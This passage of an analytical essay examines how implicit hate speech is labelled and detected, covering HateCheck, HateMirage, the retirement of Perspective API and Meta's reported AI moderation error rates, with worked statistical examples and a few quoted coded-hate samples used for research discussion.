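In the first row, extra annotators cancel out one another's mistakes. The second row could describe a post with a code such as 88 that only one person in five knows. Extra annotators make the correct label less likely here, because most of them don't know the code either. Recording that 20% found the post hateful preserves the evidence, but anyone who later applies a threshold of 0.5 will lose it by labelling the post as not hateful.

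Other disagreements are about values. Two people may understand a joke about women drivers the same way and still disagree about whether it is bad enough to count as toxic. More knowledge won't settle that, and even if both opinions are kept, a moderator still has to decide whether to remove the joke.

Researchers could separate these cases by asking every annotator to write the implied statement before giving a verdict. If the statements differ, the annotators disagree about the meaning, and someone who knows the background may be able to resolve it. If the statements match but the verdicts differ, whoever writes the guidelines has to decide which verdict is right. In *Latent Hatred*, annotators wrote implied statements only for tweets already labelled as implicit hate, so researchers can't use the statements to explain disagreements over the labels.

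### What HateCheck and HateMirage cover

HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, divides its cases into 29 tests. Eighteen cover ways of expressing hate, and eleven cover harmless text that resembles hate speech. For example, one test contains hateful slurs, and another contains slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. The harmless text also includes counterspeech that quotes hateful statements. The researchers created most cases by inserting the names of seven groups into templates.

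Such contrasts expose a classifier that relies on single words. If a hateful sentence and a harmless one contain the same slur, and the classifier reacts only to the slur, it will give both the same label and get exactly one right. Its accuracy across such pairs is 50%, the same as guessing, but guessing would get both sentences right in a quarter of the pairs and this classifier never would.

Only one of HateCheck's 29 tests is specifically for implicit hate. Its cases are remarks such as "You are just a [group] to me", which name the group openly. If all the tests were the same size, a classifier that failed this one completely would lose only about 3% of its overall score. None of the tests is for sarcasm. Every case stands alone, so HateCheck can't measure how well a classifier handles replies that depend on an earlier message.

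A similar test for conversations could keep the words fixed and change the context. For example, "I hope someone has shown her where the kitchen is" would appear under both the announcement about the new airline captain and the one about the new colleague in accounts.

*HateMirage* (Kasu, Biradar and colleagues, 2026) covers a form of hate that HateCheck leaves out, in which the hostility rests on a false story. Its comments come from YouTube videos about claims that fact-checkers had debunked, with some added from an earlier dataset. One example begins "It's not love, it's a plan" and accuses a religious group of using relationships to change people. A reader who hasn't heard the conspiracy theory about men luring women into conversion would miss much of the point. Other comments make their accusations openly, for instance that a country spread COVID on purpose, and the reader needs outside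 knowledge only to recognise that the story is false.

Each of the 4,530 comments is labelled with a target, an intent and an implication. The implication label refers to the comment's possible effect on society, not to what the comment implies. The intent label is closer to an implied statement.

GPT-4 was given fact-checks to consult when it assigned the labels and wrote the explanations, and people checked samples. Kasu and colleagues also had people write their own explanations for 500 comments and measured how similar GPT-4's were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average was 0.75 for targets, 0.70 for intents and 0.58 for implications. Targets are mostly one or two words long, which makes a close match easier, so the lower score for intents doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 was worse at identifying them.

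They then tested how closely explanations from seven models with one to eight billion parameters matched GPT-4's. Phi-3, one of the smaller models, was best at naming the target, with a similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B. Kasu and colleagues caution that Phi-3 may just write more like GPT-4, because models of that class influenced its training. Adding relevant fact-checks to the prompt raised Qwen 2.5 1.5B's score for naming the target from 0.54 to 0.62 but lowered Llama's to 0.40.

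This benchmark therefore measures how well a model explains hate, by GPT-4's standard, when it is told that the comment is hateful. It can't measure false alarms, since every comment in it is labelled hateful. Some of those labels look wrong. One commenter argues that if a certain organisation is responsible for spreading the coronavirus, then "Namaste Trump", an event held for Donald Trump in India, is more responsible. According to the reference explanation, the writer wants to highlight double standards and question the country's leaders, which is political criticism. GPT-4 also translated the comments that mixed Hindi and English, and may have lost sarcasm or wordplay.

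### Testing on someone else's dataset

A classifier that has learned to recognise implied hate should also recognise it in posts from another source. Ordinary BERT mostly fails this test: after training on *Latent Hatred*, it lost more than 20 points of F1 on each of two other datasets.

BERT may have learned shortcuts, such as the favourite topics of the hate groups that the tweets came from. But the definition of hate also differs between datasets. Researchers could test how much that matters by relabelling a sample of the second dataset using the first one's guidelines. If a classifier disagreed with 40% of the original labels but only 15% of the new ones, most of its apparent failure would come from the change of definition. If it still disagreed with nearly 40%, shortcuts would be the more likely explanation.

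Perspective has had similar trouble outside its original purpose. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Gervais and colleagues that compared Perspective's scores with human labels for political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33, so a poor choice of threshold can't explain the low score. The rarity of incivility might explain part of it. A threshold low enough to flag every tweet would give an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of tweets that are uncivil. That F1 can't exceed 0.33, so p was at most about 20%. The result is still poor, but less so than the same score would be on a test with equal numbers of civil and uncivil tweets.

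Perspective's gap between languages is harder to excuse. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, according to research by Ghosh and colleagues that Hartmann and colleagues cite. They also report that Perspective detected hate speech in real-world data very poorly, but still did better than the academic models. Those models' benchmark scores were therefore a poor guide to their performance on a platform. Classifiers that did well on older test sets have also missed much of the implied toxicity that language models write.

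### The end of Perspective API

As of early December 2026, Perspective is in its last month of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and isn't directly helping users move to another tool. Many of the published results on toxicity rely on Perspective, and from January nobody will be able to score new text with it.

Those results were already hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe work by Pozzobon and colleagues, who used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, the benchmark on which Madhavan and colleagues tested CFL. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on the toxicity section of HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. If a detoxification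 method gets a lower toxicity score than one tested two years earlier, the cause could be the change in Perspective.

The scale of the scores is another source of confusion. Jigsaw adjusted it to a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. Suppose that, in such a dataset, nine out of ten comments with a score of 0.9 really are toxic, so the odds are 9 to 1. On a site where 1.5% of comments are toxic, roughly the rate in the Wikipedia sample, and where nothing else differs, the odds become

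9 × 0.015 / 0.985 ≈ 0.14

which is a probability of about 12%. A researcher who read the score as a 90% chance of toxicity would be badly wrong.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation didn't mention. Anyone who placed a long parent comment before a reply may have received a score for the parent alone. This could have affected some experiments on conversational context, depending on how the researchers joined the texts.

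Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. The archive is less useful for detoxification, because a new language model's outputs have no stored scores. To compare the new model with an older one, researchers would have to obtain outputs from both and score them all with another tool.

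No replacement is ready to become the standard. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, rates profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users supply their own definition of harmful content, so researchers who prompt them with different definitions measure different things.

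The loss matters less for implied offence. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, so even a version that never changed wouldn't have shown whether the problem was getting better or worse.

### How many studies address implicit hate

*Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025. They judged that 17 of the studies (30.4%) fully addressed implicit hate and 20 (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Only six studies, all from 2024 or 2025, combined a language model with a structured source of knowledge, which could help interpret coded language and allusions.

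The 30.4% measures how much attention researchers pay to implicit hate, not how much of it their classifiers catch. Some of the other 39 studies may have addressed it in part, and a study that addressed it fully could still have relied on a dataset with the labelling problems described above.

### What Meta's error rates leave out

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram and rely less on outside contractors. It claimed that the new systems could adapt to slang, regional code words and the changing meanings of emojis. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives early results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but none for hate speech.

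*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees who spoke to The Guardian in November described Meta's shift from human moderators to language models as a mess. They said the systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Language models have taken over about half of human moderation requests, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta plans to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

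Meta and its employees could both be right. In this invented example, reviewers and an AI system judge the same 10,000 posts.

| Posts | Number | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, satire and coded hate | 300 | 90 (30%) | 150 (50%) |
| Everything else | 9,700 | 910 (9%) | 720 (7%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 870 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but two-thirds more on posts that depend on nuance, so employees who handle complaints about those posts would see it getting worse.

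Even a separate error rate for such posts would combine two opposite failures, removing satire and leaving coded hate up. *Elon Musk Satire* (2024), from the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes an Instagram post with a fictional thread that made fun of Musk. Meta had removed the post and reversed its decision only after the Board raised the case. A system that never removed anything would make no mistakes on satire but miss all the coded hate, and its combined error rate could be low or high depending on the mix of posts.

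Meta counts mistakes by comparing the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, but reviewers can miss implied offence too. The Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech* concerns two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. Twelve people reported one post and 62 reported the other. Meta's classifiers identified both posts but took no action, and human reviewers left them up on appeal. Meta removed them only after the Board selected the cases. If a test had used the reviewers' original decisions as the correct answers, an AI that removed the posts would have been marked wrong on both.

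The same errors can enter the training data. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Reviewers got both emoji cases wrong at that stage. Meta told the Board that it used language models mainly to recheck content already flagged for removal. These checks can save satire from removal, but they won't catch coded hate that the first system let through.

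Meta publishes other figures, which measure different things. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was wrong. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that less than 0.1% of all content was wrongly removed in one quarter. The second figure looks far better only because it is a share of everything posted rather than of enforcement actions. Suppose a platform removes 5,000 of a million posts, 450 of them wrongly. Its precision is 91%, and it has wrongly removed 0.045% of all posts. If 20,000 of the million posts broke the rules, it also missed 15,450 of them, which neither figure takes into account.

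Meta also estimates the prevalence of hateful conduct, which includes violations it missed. But it plans to use AI to help measure prevalence across its platforms. If that AI overlooks the same coded posts as the AI that enforces the rules, the estimate will omit them too. Detoxification has a similar problem, because a sarcastic rewrite can get past both the guide and the judge.

To settle the disagreement with its employees, Meta would have to report how much coded hate and hateful sarcasm its systems catch, and how much harmless satire and sarcasm they remove. It would have to do this for each language and include human reviewers' results on the same posts. The people who decide the correct answers would have to see the whole conversation and know the local codes, and Meta would have to publish how often they agreed. The Oversight Board has already asked Meta to publish its internal audits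 of how accurately people and automated systems enforce the rules on hateful conduct.

Recall, the share of implied hate that a system catches, takes the most work to measure of these figures because someone has to look for the cases the system missed. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of a million posts. Reviewers check 500 of the flagged posts and find implied hate in 100, which suggests a total of 2,000 among the flagged posts. They check 500 of the other 990,000 and find one case, which suggests 1,980 more. The estimated recall is about 50%. Finding no cases among the unflagged posts would have raised the estimate to 100%, and finding two would have lowered it to 34%. For a useful estimate, reviewers would need to read many thousands of unflagged posts, or sample more heavily where implied hate is more likely, such as in replies to posts about minorities, and then correct for the uneven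 sampling.
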